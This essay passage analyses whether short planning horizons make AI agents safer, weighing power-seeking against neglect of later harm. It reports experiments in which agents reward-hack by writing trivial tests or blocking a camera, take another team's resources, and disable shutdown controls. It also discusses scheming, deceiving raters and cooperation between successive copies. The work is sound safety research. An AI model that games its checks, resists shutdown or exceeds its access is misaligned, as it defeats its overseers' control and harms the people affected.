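The second premise holds by design for Holtman's agent, which plans only *N* steps ahead in an internal projection of the world. Holtman claims three benefits for this design. The first is that the agent is easier to oversee because it starts no long-term projects, so people have fewer possible plans to consider when predicting where its actions might lead.

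The second benefit is that some mistakes in the reward function matter less. If designers accidentally reward an event that cannot happen for another fifty years, an agent that plans one day ahead will not work toward it. For the same reason, the agent will also ignore a correct penalty for a disaster in fifty years.

Finally, people could exploit the short horizon if they ever had to fight the agent. For example, they could prepare a countermeasure that takes effect after *N* steps, and the agent would not start defending itself until the effect came within its horizon. This would work only if the agent could not mount an effective defense in *N* steps.

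### A room that opens only after the episode

In Holtman's design, power could still be useful to the agent within the *N* steps. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) try to rule this out through physical isolation, at least for power over the outside world. Their agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent tries to maximize only its total reward for the current episode.

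The operator can press a button to leave, but the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent gets 0 for any steps that remain. No information can leave the room while the door is closed. If the agent persuaded the operator to give it control of a company, it would get that control only after the last reward of the episode, so the control would be useless to it.

However, the agent has to learn how the world works and could learn something false. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that believes its reward is the number stored in the computer's memory rather than the number the operator typed. It might then trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that later changes the stored number. As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, this belief fits the agent's experience as well as the true one.

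To discourage such beliefs, Cohen and colleagues make the agent favor models of the world that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. A model that covers only the room should need less memory than one that also tracks events outside. If a model uses ℓ cells of memory during an episode, its initial weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. A smaller β penalizes memory use more heavily.

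They call a model benign if, roughly, its rewards do not depend on outside events that the agent caused during the same episode. They prove that

$$\lim_{\beta \to 0} P(\text{from some episode onward, the agent plans only with benign models}) = 1$$

The proof assumes that the agent gives some initial weight to the true model of the world. To ensure this, the agent must consider so many models that nobody could run it in practice. The proof also assumes that nobody tampers with the computer, and that any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign needs more memory than the true one. The evidence for the last assumption is indirect. Among the better-performing agents on a public leaderboard, memory use rose with the size of the environment.

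The theorem does not give the number of episodes before the agent settles on benign models, so the agent might plan with a dangerous model early on. Even with a perfect model, it could seek power inside the room. For example, it has a reason to keep the operator there because it loses reward if the operator leaves early.

The agent also earns reward for a convincing answer, whether or not the answer is correct. Cohen and colleagues do not consider this kind of deception dangerous, because operators can discover a faulty answer, learn from it and try again. But if operators build a bridge from a convincing but faulty design, the bridge collapses after the episode ends, so the agent has no reason to prevent the collapse.

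### Power and the discount factor

A short horizon is useful as a precaution only if agents with longer horizons would tend to seek power. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, studied when this is true of agents that always find the best plan. They define the power of a state *s* by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions *R*:

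$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here *V*\* is the highest discounted return the agent could get from *s*. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for the present state, because the agent can no longer change it. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state has a random reward between 0 and 1. A shut-down agent stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average reward of a single state. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one has power 2/3, the average of the higher of two random rewards.

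The discount factor γ determines how much such options affect the agent's choices. When γ is 0, the agent considers only the reward of the next state, so options beyond it make no difference. When γ is 1, the agent considers its long-run average reward. Turner and colleagues prove that, in this case, most reward functions lead it to avoid shutdown, because shutdown is a single state and an active agent can usually reach several others.

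Turner and colleagues also prove that, for every value of γ, an agent does at least as well by keeping its options open under most reward functions. The proof requires one branch to contain a copy of everything the other branch offers, and real environments rarely have such exact symmetry. They conjecture, but do not prove, that agents with γ close to 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

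To define "most," Turner and colleagues take a reward function, consider every way of reassigning its rewards to different states, and count how many of the resulting functions favor each choice.

A small example shows how the attraction of options grows with the time until a deadline. An agent has to choose between two doors. The first leads to a state that it can never leave. The second leads to a hallway for one step and then to any one of nine rooms, where the agent stays. Each state again has a random reward between 0 and 1 per step. On average, the hallway pays 0.5 and the best of the nine rooms pays 0.9. With *h* steps until the deadline, the chance that the second door is better is

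$$\frac{0.5 + 0.9\,(h-1)}{h}$$

| Steps until the deadline | Chance that the door with more options is better |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 70% |
| 10 | 86% |
| No deadline | 90% |

Half of the total increase comes from lengthening the horizon from one step to two, because the options become useful at the second step. A ten-step horizon removes almost none of the attraction here. To remove it, the horizon has to end before the power becomes useful.

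### How MONA shortens the horizon in training

Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) is a training method with a horizon of one step (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). It rewards each action for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer, either a person or another AI model, expects it to be later. Because the overseer looks ahead, the agent can still learn tasks that take many steps.

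Ordinary reinforcement learning favors an action if the immediate reward plus all expected later rewards is high. MONA replaces those later rewards with the overseer's approval:

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_{a}\left(r^I(s_i,a) + r^A(s_i,a)\right)$$

Here π(*s*ᵢ) is the action the agent takes at step *i*, *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward, and *r*ᴬ is the approval. The overseer has to judge the action by its predicted consequences, because if approval depended on what actually happened afterward, later outcomes would affect the agent's reward again and could restore the incentive MONA removes.

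In the example with the other team's servers, ordinary reinforcement learning would reinforce the three steps the agent took to gain control because it later cleared more requests. With MONA, each step is reinforced only by the reward the agent gets for it at the time. If the overseer sees no good reason for the agent to control the servers, the agent has no incentive to take control of them.

Farquhar and colleagues express this difference as a theorem about control incentives. An agent has a control incentive on a variable if it could earn more reward by controlling that variable directly. To find these incentives, they draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. An incentive exists if a path of arrows leads from the action, through the variable, to a reward that counts for that action.

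In the diagram, the action at step *i* affects the state *s*ᵢ, which affects the next state, and so on until the last step *T*. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the rewards at all these steps count, so the agent has an incentive to control every state from *s*ᵢ to *s*_T and every reward along the way. With MONA, the action still affects the later states, but those states don't affect any reward that counts for that action. The agent therefore has an incentive to control *s*ᵢ, the immediate reward and the approval, but not any later state or reward.

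The incentive to control the approval is a weakness. An agent could benefit from falsely convincing a human rater that an action will turn out well.

### Easy tests and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in an unwanted way through steps that work only in combination. Such hacking need not involve power-seeking in the full sense, but it has the same structure, because an early step gives the agent control over something that increases its reward later.

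In one experiment, the agent, a language model called Gemini 1.5 Flash, read a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it and then wrote a program to solve it. A second model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's score depended mainly on how many of the agent's own tests it passed. The prompts told the agent to be a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it.

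After about 500 training steps, the agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning typically wrote one trivial test and repeated it ten times. For a list-sorting problem, it tested only an already sorted list, then submitted a program that returned its input unchanged.

The MONA agent received the same rewards, but the program's score did not count toward the test-writing step, so writing easy tests earned it nothing extra. It wrote a program that actually sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, agents trained the ordinary way earned more reward on average, but MONA agents did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

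The second experiment used a 4 × 4 grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 for each step, with a limit of 50 steps. A camera pointed at the hole ended the episode when it detected a box going in. The designers wanted the agent to push in one box, but it could block the camera with a box and then push in both. Blocking the camera fits the first premise of the safety argument, because the agent loses a few hundredths of a point now and gains a point later.

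*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the rates from the data that Farquhar and colleagues released. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning used the camera-blocking trick 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA, the rates were 0.0% and 99.9%. Farquhar and colleagues also applied MONA to an agent that already blocked the camera every time, and it learned to stop. MONA therefore did not work only by keeping the agent from discovering the trick.

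These MONA agents had an ideal overseer, whose approval was based on calculating the best intended behavior. Heath replaced it with an overseer that had learned from examples. The best resulting agent never used the trick of blocking the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes this low rate to too little training, since the agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. Because the agent rarely completed the task, its result is weak evidence that a learned overseer would keep a capable agent from blocking the camera.

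### The costs and gaps of MONA

A MONA agent learns only plans whose steps look promising to its overseer, so it may miss good plans that nobody else understands. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought it was a blunder but later recognized it as brilliant. An overseer would probably have disapproved of the move, so a MONA agent would have found it difficult or impossible to learn.

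MONA agents can still do better than their overseers. Farquhar and colleagues proved that if the approval equals the reward an expert would go on to earn after the agent's action, the agent does at least as well as the expert. But they thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the AI systems of 2025, and advised developers to try closer monitoring first.

MONA cannot prevent reward hacking that takes a single step. In the programming experiment, the agent could still write a program that recognized the tests and returned the expected answers without solving the problem. A chatbot that flatters its user also earns its reward in the same step. Power-seeking can fit into one step too, if the agent can write and run a script that takes control of a server and uses it immediately.

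Designers therefore have to make the steps small enough that no single step could do unacceptable harm. Farquhar and colleagues warn that strongly superhuman agents might need very short steps, and say it is uncertain how short. They add that an agent could set up a longer hack by accident if the first step happened to earn a reward for another reason. They consider this much less dangerous than a hack the agent plans.

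### Power that pays off before the deadline

Some kinds of power are useful within minutes. A stolen password can give an agent access at once, and extra computing power can speed up whatever it is doing. Supporters of short horizons can reply that the power to threaten people on a large scale takes much longer to build, unless successive agents build it up. Designers can also delay the benefit of gaining power. If a person must approve every request for more servers and approval takes an hour, an agent with half an hour left gains nothing by asking, though it could still gain by breaking in.

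The first reply becomes weaker as agents get faster. An agent that takes ten actions per second can take 36,000 in an hour, while a person who takes one every ten seconds would need 100 hours. Holtman measures the horizon in steps instead of time, so a faster agent can't plan more actions. But it could still do a lot in a few steps if one command can start a thousand programs.

An agent also loses reward if it is shut down before the deadline. Suppose the web-service agent has ten steps left, each worth 1 point, and the engineer will switch it off halfway through them with probability *p*. The agent can use one step to disable the switch and then earn 9 points for certain. If it leaves the switch alone, it earns 10 − 5*p* points on average. Disabling the switch is therefore better if *p* is above 20%.

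This incentive fades as the deadline approaches. With two steps left, disabling the switch uses one step and guarantees the agent 1 point from the other, but it would earn at least 1 point by leaving the switch alone. At the deadline, it has no more points to lose. A short horizon therefore makes a planned shutdown safer, but it may not help in an emergency, when people need to stop the agent in the middle of its task.

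Holtman also describes an agent that plans in a projection where the stop button has no effect, so it does not count being stopped as a loss. It could still have an indirect reason to block the button. If its goal is to make paperclips, it might plan to threaten people until they help, and in its projection the threats might work better when nobody can reach the button.

With MONA, a later shutdown doesn't reduce the reward for the agent's current action, so the agent has no direct incentive to avoid it. But a running agent seems more likely to finish the task, so a careless overseer could approve of actions that keep it running, which would restore the incentive.

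### Evidence from short tasks

Language-model agents do sometimes take forbidden resources or disable controls during short tasks. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven tasks like those an office assistant might do on a computer. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, an agent that was short of money for cloud services could take credits from another team's budget. In another, it could disable the controls that were about to shut down a machine it was using.

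The researchers varied whether the shortcut was allowed, whether it was useful and whether the official procedure worked. The agents used the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never used it.

| Condition | Runs in which the agent used the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Forbidden, official procedure works | 4 of 210 |
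| Forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 of 210 |
| Allowed and useful | 17 of 210 |
| Allowed but useless | 1 of 210 |

The agents used the shortcut far more often when it helped them finish the task, which suggests that they took it at least partly for that reason. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the logs of all 86 cases and found that the agent had tried the official procedure first in 74. Telling the agents that success was critical did not change how often they used the shortcut.

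These results support the objection that power can help an agent before its deadline. But they do not test the safety argument directly, because the researchers did not vary whether the benefit came before or after the end of the task. Some of the shortcuts were ordinary rule-breaking, such as leaving hidden notes for a later session. The seven tasks are also too few to show how often agents take such shortcuts in real work.

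Earlier experiments found that agents often sabotaged their own shutdown during simple math tasks. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues note that a later analysis attributed much of this to unclear instructions, so the high rates may be weak evidence that the agents wanted to keep running.

### Would an agent with a long horizon seek power?

If agents rarely seek dangerous amounts of power even with long horizons, a short horizon prevents less harm than its supporters expect. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that the case for expecting such power-seeking is weaker than it looks. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, intelligent agents are likely to pursue power because it would help with a wide range of goals. Thorstad separates the claim that power would help from the claim that agents will pursue it. He writes that money would help him with many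 of his goals, but he would not rob a bank for it, because he also values fairness, the law and the welfare of others.

Thorstad objects that the theorems of Turner and colleagues do not show that agents will pursue enough power to permanently disempower humanity. The theorems suggest that an agent will avoid being shut down, but it may do that without trying to take control from people.

He also objects to counting options. Suppose designers replaced the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and can never leave. Dreamland offers more options than the rest of the environment, so by the same counting method, most reward functions would favor entering it. If, as one could reply, a sensible agent would see little difference between Dreamland and being shut down, then the number of states does not tell us much about whether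 it would avoid shutdown either.

Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on the rewards it actually has. Even if most ways of reassigning those rewards would make it avoid shutdown, we would still learn little about what it will do. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to choose good rewards, but add that rewards that do not encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to find. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends the theorems from perfect planners to many other ways of making decisions. This makes the results more realistic but does not answer Thorstad's objection, because the extended theorems are still about how many possible objectives favor power.

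Thorstad's bank example also points to a problem with short horizons. A person who cares about others has a reason not to rob the bank, but a short-horizon agent gives no weight to harm that comes after its deadline. Suppose the web-service agent gains 4 points before five o'clock by taking the other team's servers, and the other team loses 500 points overnight when its work fails. An agent that counted both the gain and the loss would leave the servers alone, but the short-horizon agent takes them. When power benefits the agent before the deadline and the harm comes later, a short horizon makes power-seeking more likely.

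## Does an agent trained on short episodes stay short-sighted?

The last section assumed that an agent has the horizon its designers intended. Holtman can build a horizon into his planner, but nobody can do this with a language model. Developers can only train it on episodes of a certain length and hope that it learns to ignore what happens after an episode ends. If they train the web-service agent on simulated one-hour incidents, it might still learn the goal of keeping the service running all year. It would then be less likely to leave the monitor off, but it would have more reason to gather power.

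### What short episodes leave open

A reward can depend only on what has happened by the time the agent receives it. Suppose one agent's goal is to keep a service running until the end of the hour, and another's is to keep it running forever. If both repair a fault in the same way, they get the same reward, and training does not favor either goal.

Training can separate a short-sighted agent from one that cares about the future only when caring about the future lowers the agent's reward. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, imagines a model that has five minutes to solve a math problem. The model calculates that the problem is more likely to be solved eventually if it spends the time writing a letter urging the world to work on it. The letter earns no reward, so training makes such letters less likely.

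If the agent can prevent later harm without losing any reward in every training episode, the weight it gives to later losses, *w*, could end up at almost any value.

Carlsmith gives reasons to expect some long-range concern by default. A natural goal, such as solving the assigned problem, has no time limit, and a model that has only five minutes to work may still care afterward whether the problem gets solved. Models may also learn to measure time in clicks or tokens, and a habit of finishing within 100 clicks does not set a date after which outcomes stop mattering to the model.

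### Three routes to a longer goal

A beyond-episode goal is a goal about outcomes after the agent's training episode ends. Carlsmith worries about such goals because they could lead to scheming, in which a model understands its training process and gets high scores as part of a plan to gain power later. He describes three ways a model could develop a beyond-episode goal.

A model could acquire a long-term goal before it understands that it is in training. If it gets reward for collecting gold coins and doesn't know that other episodes exist, wanting coins for all time earns as much reward as wanting them now. Once it understands its situation, it may decide to score well so that training leaves this goal intact.

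The goal could also appear after the model understands its training. Carlsmith's example is an AI scientist that gradually comes to want to understand as much of the universe as it can, and only later realizes that scoring well in training would help it do that.

On the third route, training lengthens a short-term goal because the longer goal produces higher scores. Suppose a model wants to satisfy its curiosity within the episode, which sometimes distracts it from the task. If it wanted to satisfy its curiosity for years to come, it might stick to the task for now to protect that goal.

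One difficulty with the third route is that training changes a model in tiny steps, each of which has to raise the reward. A slightly longer-lasting curiosity may not lead to scheming at all. Carlsmith compares this to trying to make someone who mainly wants to spend time with family devote themselves to the distant future by slightly adjusting their brain's connections. He does not rule the route out, because people have also wrongly thought that eyes could not evolve in small steps.

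A model might also settle on a long-term goal when it reflects on its jumbled habits and impulses, as some people do after studying ethics. Carlsmith doubts that this is typical, because many reflective people still choose short-term goals. *Fitness-Seekers*, an analysis by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, gives a reason for more concern. If a model has mostly short-term goals and a few long-term ones, the long-term goals may win out, because a desire for immediate reward gives the model little reason to preserve that desire.

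Developers can try to train away long-term goals. For example, they could offer the model a choice between more coins in this episode and more coins over all time, and penalize it for choosing the second. Carlsmith expects this to work best before the model understands its training. Once it does, a scheming model might choose more coins in this episode to avoid having its goal changed.

### Longer episodes

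Training on month-long episodes would directly reward a model for considering the whole month, but it could not reward concern for the distant future. Carlsmith still thinks longer episodes make beyond-episode goals somewhat more likely, because the model gets more practice at predicting and thinking about later consequences. He also has a vaguer intuition, which he finds hard to justify, that a model used to caring about a month or a year would more easily come to care about the indefinite future.

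Habits from long training examples can carry over to short tasks. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares agents trained on recordings of different lengths. On one simple text-editing task, an agent trained on shorter recordings succeeded in 5 of 8 attempts and averaged 13 rounds, while one trained on recordings twice as long succeeded in 3 of 8 and averaged 23 rounds. Eight attempts are too few to show which agent was better, and an agent that keeps working for too long does not necessarily care about the distant future.

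Developers may also deliberately use short episodes to teach long-term goals. A developer who wants a model to maximize a company's profit over a year can't wait a year after every attempt, so they might reward actions that look likely to raise the year's profit. MONA's overseer makes similar predictions, but Farquhar and colleagues use them to keep the agent from planning for later rewards.

Carlsmith points out that an overseer's predictions of a plan's long-term effects are a noisy guide to the goals a model has learned. An overseer may see that a plan will probably make the company successful in three years but miss the harm it will do to others. The overseer would then give the model the same reward whether or not its goals include avoiding that harm.

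### Short-sighted training and short-sighted reasoning

The forum post *Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes myopic training, which rewards only near-term results, from myopic cognition, in which the agent considers only near-term results. Myopic training may produce myopic cognition but does not guarantee it. Language models, for example, learn by predicting the next token, but Carlsmith notes that their standard design also rewards internal work that helps with later tokens.

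There is some evidence that the training horizon affects how far ahead a model plans. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) reports an experiment with a small Qwen2.5 model on a numerical task described in words. When training rewarded each step separately, the model chose as if it were looking one step ahead. When the reward depended on the final outcome, its choices were closer to those of a full plan. The difference remained when the researchers reworded the descriptions. But the experiment measured the model's planning horizon, not its horizon of concern.

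*Open Problems with Myopia* uses a button to test whether an agent cares about later episodes. An agent that presses it gains 1 point in this episode and loses 10 in the next. The goal is an agent that reliably presses the button, because one that gives up reward now for more later might also deceive its developers. But pressing the button is also a clear case of neglect, so an agent that passes this safety test would also leave the monitor off.

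Even an agent that cares only about the current episode might not press the button. It may reason that the agent in the previous episode thinks as it does and probably made the same choice. If *q* is the probability that the two choices match, the agent expects

$$\text{press: } 1 - 10q \qquad\qquad \text{refrain: } -10(1-q)$$

Refraining looks better when *q* is above 55%. The agent cannot change what the previous agent did, but it treats its own choice as evidence of that. An agent that considers only the effects of its choice would press, because pressing adds a point whatever the previous agent did.

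Uncertainty about time can have a similar effect. Suppose pressing the button takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000. Even an agent with entirely short-term motives should refrain if it doesn't know which step it is on and thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is already past step 1,000.

An agent may also misjudge where its episode ends. Redwood Research defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward. Many conversations form a single episode if they contribute to one reward. When a model does some work and then gets a separate reward for checking it, the work and the check are different episodes. A model that regards its whole period of use as one episode would have much more time to gain power than one that expects its reward after a single task.

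A model could also care about less than the whole episode. Redwood Research describes a model that cares only about the return on its current action. When the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting, this return equals the reward for the whole episode, so the model normally behaves like one that cares about the whole episode. The difference might matter if a plan to seize power required coordination across many actions.

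### Harmlessness that outlasts the conversation

Developers often want a model to give weight to consequences that occur after the episode ends. Carlsmith observes that AI companies train models to be harmless using fairly short conversations, but they want a model to refuse to help build a bomb even if nobody will set it off for ten years. They also wouldn't want a model to complete a short task in a way that poisons the drinking water a century later.

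Training an agent to avoid this neglect conflicts with training away long-term goals. Suppose the web-service agent clears one fewer request so that it can switch the monitor back on. Developers would penalize that choice to keep the agent short-sighted, but the penalty would teach it to neglect what happens to the service overnight. If they rewarded the choice to prevent neglect, the agent might learn to care about the service's future in general.

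Developers could extend the agent's concern without meaning to. Suppose they investigate each overnight crash and penalize the agent that caused it. The reward now depends on what happens the next morning, so training pushes the agent to consider that too. It may learn to leave the monitor on, or to hide its part in the crash until the investigation is over.

Whether it is dangerous for an agent to care about outcomes after its deadline depends on whether it has to optimize those outcomes to avoid causing later harm. One argument is that it does. A model can recognize a request for a bomb from the words alone, but to avoid poisoning the water by some unfamiliar process, it has to predict the poisoning and give it weight. An agent that wants as few bombings as possible over ten years might go beyond refusing such requests and take control of a chemical supplier to prevent a hundred bombings.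 It would then have a reason to gather power and avoid being shut down.

The opposing argument treats harmlessness as a property of what the agent does. Carlsmith notes that a model could care that its answer is honest without caring about the answer's consequences. Similarly, a model could refuse to help with bombs without trying to reduce the number of bombs in the world. It might predict an action's long-term effects to judge whether the action is harmful, but it would use the prediction only to rule out actions, not to find an outcome to pursue.

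An agent can refuse without optimizing later outcomes, so the second argument seems right about what is possible. An agent that only avoids causing harm also has little reason to resist shutdown, since it usually causes no harm once it has stopped. There are exceptions, such as an agent that has switched off a monitor and needs one more step to switch it back on.

Training on refusals may not determine which kind of agent developers get. A model with a rule against helping to build bombs and a model with the goal of preventing all bombings would both refuse in every training conversation. Developers could try to tell them apart by giving each a chance to break into a computer to stop someone else's bomb. The model with only the rule would have no reason to break in, but a scheming model might also decline if it suspected a test.

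People can also do some of the looking ahead. Carlsmith imagines asking a short-sighted AI for a legal and ethical way to make a billion dollars within a year. The AI cares only about the reward for its next suggestion. If its user can recognize good suggestions, even ones they couldn't have thought of, the AI's best way to get reward is to give good advice. This works only if the user can spot harmful plans, and Carlsmith acknowledges that some important tasks may be too hard to check.

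### A chain of one-day traders

Suppose a bank starts a new copy of a trading agent each morning, rewards it for that day's profit and shuts it down at night. A copy can spend 1 point of its profit preparing a trade that will earn the next copy 10. Some people expect each copy to prepare a trade for the next, while others expect each copy to use the trade it inherits without preparing another. The table shows today's profit from these trades.

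| | Today's copy prepares a trade | Today's copy does not |
|---|---|---|
| Yesterday's copy prepared a trade | 9 | 10 |
| Yesterday's copy did not | −1 | 0 |

The argument for cooperation is based on comparing whole chains of copies. If every copy prepares a trade, the first loses 1 point and each later copy gains 9, for a total of 890 points over 100 days, or 8.9 per day. A chain in which no copy prepares gets nothing. A bank that rewards daily profit might therefore expect to end up with agents that prepare for the next day.

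The case against comes from comparing the choices open to a single copy. Today's copy can check its account to see whether yesterday's copy prepared a trade. Either way, it earns 1 point more by preparing nothing, because yesterday's copy has already shut down and cannot take back what it prepared.

The two sides disagree about whether yesterday's choice stays fixed when today's choice changes. If it does, the copy chooses within one row of the table, and not preparing is better. If all the copies must act alike, the only possible results are 9 and 0, and preparing is better.

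The same difference may explain why, in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues, some agents learned to give to the next day's agent under Q-learning but not under policy gradients. Carlsmith explains that policy gradients, at least in their basic form, reinforce whichever action earned more from the day's starting point, but not the earlier behavior that led to a good starting point. Q-learning instead keeps an average of the rewards that came with each action. If an agent that usually cooperates also usually starts from a good position, the gifts it received from earlier days raise the average for cooperating.

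Developers can also select whole policies without intending to. In another of Carlsmith's examples, 1,000 agents each play 100 games, and the developer keeps the one that does best in the last game. This favors agents that sacrifice earlier games to improve their chances in the last. A bank that trained its traders on daily profit but chose between two versions by their profit over 100 days would favor the version that prepares for later days. Carlsmith expects this selection to be much weaker than training itself in some cases.

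Cooperation between copies would bring back some of the danger that short horizons are meant to remove. Each copy could spend a little of its day gaining access to other computers until a later copy had enough power to do serious harm. The copies would also take more account of what affects their successors, but they would have no new reason to protect anyone else, so a trading agent might leave its successor a good position while the bank's customers took a loss.

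Some language-model agents already work in chains of conversations. In *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026), an agent can clear its conversation and continue with only its instructions, the original question and its saved memory. The researchers split 3,173 recordings at the 509 points where an agent did this, making 3,682 training conversations. A model trained to imitate these conversations can learn to leave useful notes for the next one, even though each is a separate training example.

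### Can short-term systems do enough?

Long-term goals in AI would be easier to avoid if people didn't need systems that have them. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), Barak and Edelman argued that most of AI's usefulness will come from systems with short-term goals, such as designing a bridge or writing a program. People can judge this work when it is finished, but they can judge a ten-year company strategy only after following it. They also argued that to take control, an AI with long-term goals would have to outcompete people helped by powerful AI with short-term goals.

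Barak and Edelman expect greater intelligence to help less with distant goals because the world is harder to predict further ahead. As evidence, they cite test scores of Swedish men. Heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.2 for doctors, but earned three times as much as the doctors. This is weak evidence that intelligence matters little for long-range planning, since these executives scored well above average and companies also choose leaders for their experience.

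They also argue that long tasks are harder to learn by reinforcement. If each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, an agent has about a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps but only a 0.004% chance of getting through 1,000. On the longer task, it would almost never receive a reward to learn from. Researchers have since found ways to reduce such problems. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026), for example, uses the known outcome of an attempt to give the agent a steadier learning signal over long tasks.

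Barak and Edelman doubt that short-term training would reliably produce long-term goals. They consider an AI programmer that also writes the tests for its own later work. It could write a faulty test, which would lower its score now but raise its later scores. They expect it not to, because training rewards each task separately. They argue that a long-term goal would emerge consistently only if it were correlated with the short-term objective.

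Carlsmith's account of scheming suggests how that correlation could arise. Once a model understands its training, almost any long-term goal may give it a reason to score well. Carlsmith is concerned that some powerful systems might develop long-term goals, while Barak and Edelman address whether all of them would. Barak and Edelman concede that a system could develop such goals by accident, but think preventing this would be easier than aligning a system built to have them.

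Another reply is that the tasks AI can usefully do keep getting longer. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it would take a person. *METR Time Horizons* reported that this length was growing about tenfold per year, up from about threefold before 2024, but predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. At the faster rate, a system that could do an eight-hour task would be able to do an 800-hour task two years later.

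This makes a short horizon harder to maintain, but it does not refute Barak and Edelman, because even an 800-hour programming task can have a result that people can check at the end. A company that wants its AI to complete such tasks has a reason to train it on longer episodes, and it will be under pressure to do so if a competitor gains even a modest advantage that way.

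## How the two dangers change with the length of the horizon

An agent that wants exactly what its designers want and cares about the whole future behaves worse if they shorten its horizon, because to get a benefit now, it will use up resources that people need later. If they keep shortening the horizon, the trend eventually reverses, because the agent becomes too short-sighted to carry out very destructive plans and easier for people to control.

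The turning point depends on how capable the agent is. A weak agent may be fairly harmless with a horizon of a day, but an extremely capable one might do great damage within hours, and even a horizon of a few seconds might not make it safe.

This argument assumes the agent has the right goals, but an agent with the wrong goals may be most dangerous when its horizon is long. Designers who are unsure of an agent's goals have to consider that a longer horizon can reduce neglect but also encourage power-seeking.

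### Two thresholds

A small model with purely illustrative numbers shows how the two can overlap. The web-service agent can switch the monitor back on at a cost of *c* points now, which prevents a loss of *D* points *d* steps later. It can also take another team's servers, which costs *k* points now and earns *g* points at every step. Only the next *H* steps count toward its objective. The agent then follows two rules:

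$$\text{switch on the monitor if } H \ge d \text{ and } D > c \qquad\qquad \text{take the servers if } H > \frac{k}{g}$$

Let *c* = 1, *D* = 10, *d* = 5, *k* = 12 and *g* = 1. The agent switches on the monitor if its horizon is at least 5 steps, and takes the servers if its horizon is longer than 12. With a horizon of 5 to 12 steps, it does neither kind of harm. The table compares this case with one where the loss comes later and one where the agent makes better use of the servers.

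| Horizon | Loss at step 5, servers earn 1 per step | Loss at step 30, servers earn 1 per step | Loss at step 5, servers earn 3 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | Neglect | Neglect | Neglect |
| 8 steps | Neither | Neglect | Power-seeking |
| 20 steps | Power-seeking | Both | Power-seeking |

If the loss comes at step 30, no horizon is safe. An agent with a horizon of 13 to 29 steps both takes the servers and leaves the monitor off, so lengthening the horizon from 8 steps to 20 adds a second harm without removing the first.

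If the servers earn 3 points per step, they earn back the points spent on them after 4 steps. An agent with a horizon of 4 steps or less neglects the loss, and one with a longer horizon takes the servers. The safe range has disappeared because the agent has become more capable, although its horizon and the loss have not changed.

In general, a safe horizon exists only if *d* is no greater than *k*/*g*, which means the loss has to occur before the agent could profit from the servers.

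A fast AI may be able to seek power even with a short horizon. In an essay on the conditions for dangerous power-seeking, Carlsmith notes that an AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to hack into extra computers, but that this depends on how fast it works.

Suppose each step in the model takes a minute, so the servers yield a net gain after 12 minutes and the loss comes after 5. If the agent becomes ten times as fast, the servers yield a net gain after 72 seconds. The loss still comes after 5 minutes because it depends on how quickly the memory fills up. No horizon is then both long enough to prevent neglect and short enough to prevent power-seeking.

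Real agents also face many possible losses and many sources of power. To avoid every harm, the horizon would have to reach the latest serious loss and still end before the quickest source of power became useful. A stolen password may be useful within a minute, while a slow leak may take ten hours to bring down a service. Turner suggests that greedier agents might tend to gather power that is useful soon, and more patient agents power that is useful later. If so, shortening the horizon may change which kind of power an agent seeks.

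### The same agent at different times

The horizon is constant in the model, which fits Holtman's moving-window agent. An agent with a fixed deadline has less and less time left, so it can pass through both dangers in a single episode.

With the original numbers and an episode of 20 steps, the agent has more than 12 steps left during the first 8, and a reason to take the servers. During the next 8, neither danger is present. During the last 4, the agent ignores any loss five steps away. Shortening the episode to 12 steps removes the reason to take the servers, but the agent still ignores such losses during the last 4 steps.

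Fitness-seekers are AIs that mainly want to do well by whatever standard is used to train or evaluate them, such as the reward for the current task. As a precaution, Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* suggests giving many agents small tasks, such as improving one part of a training process with a small share of the budget, instead of giving one agent the task of advancing AI in general. An agent with a small task has less opportunity to gain from an ambitious plan.

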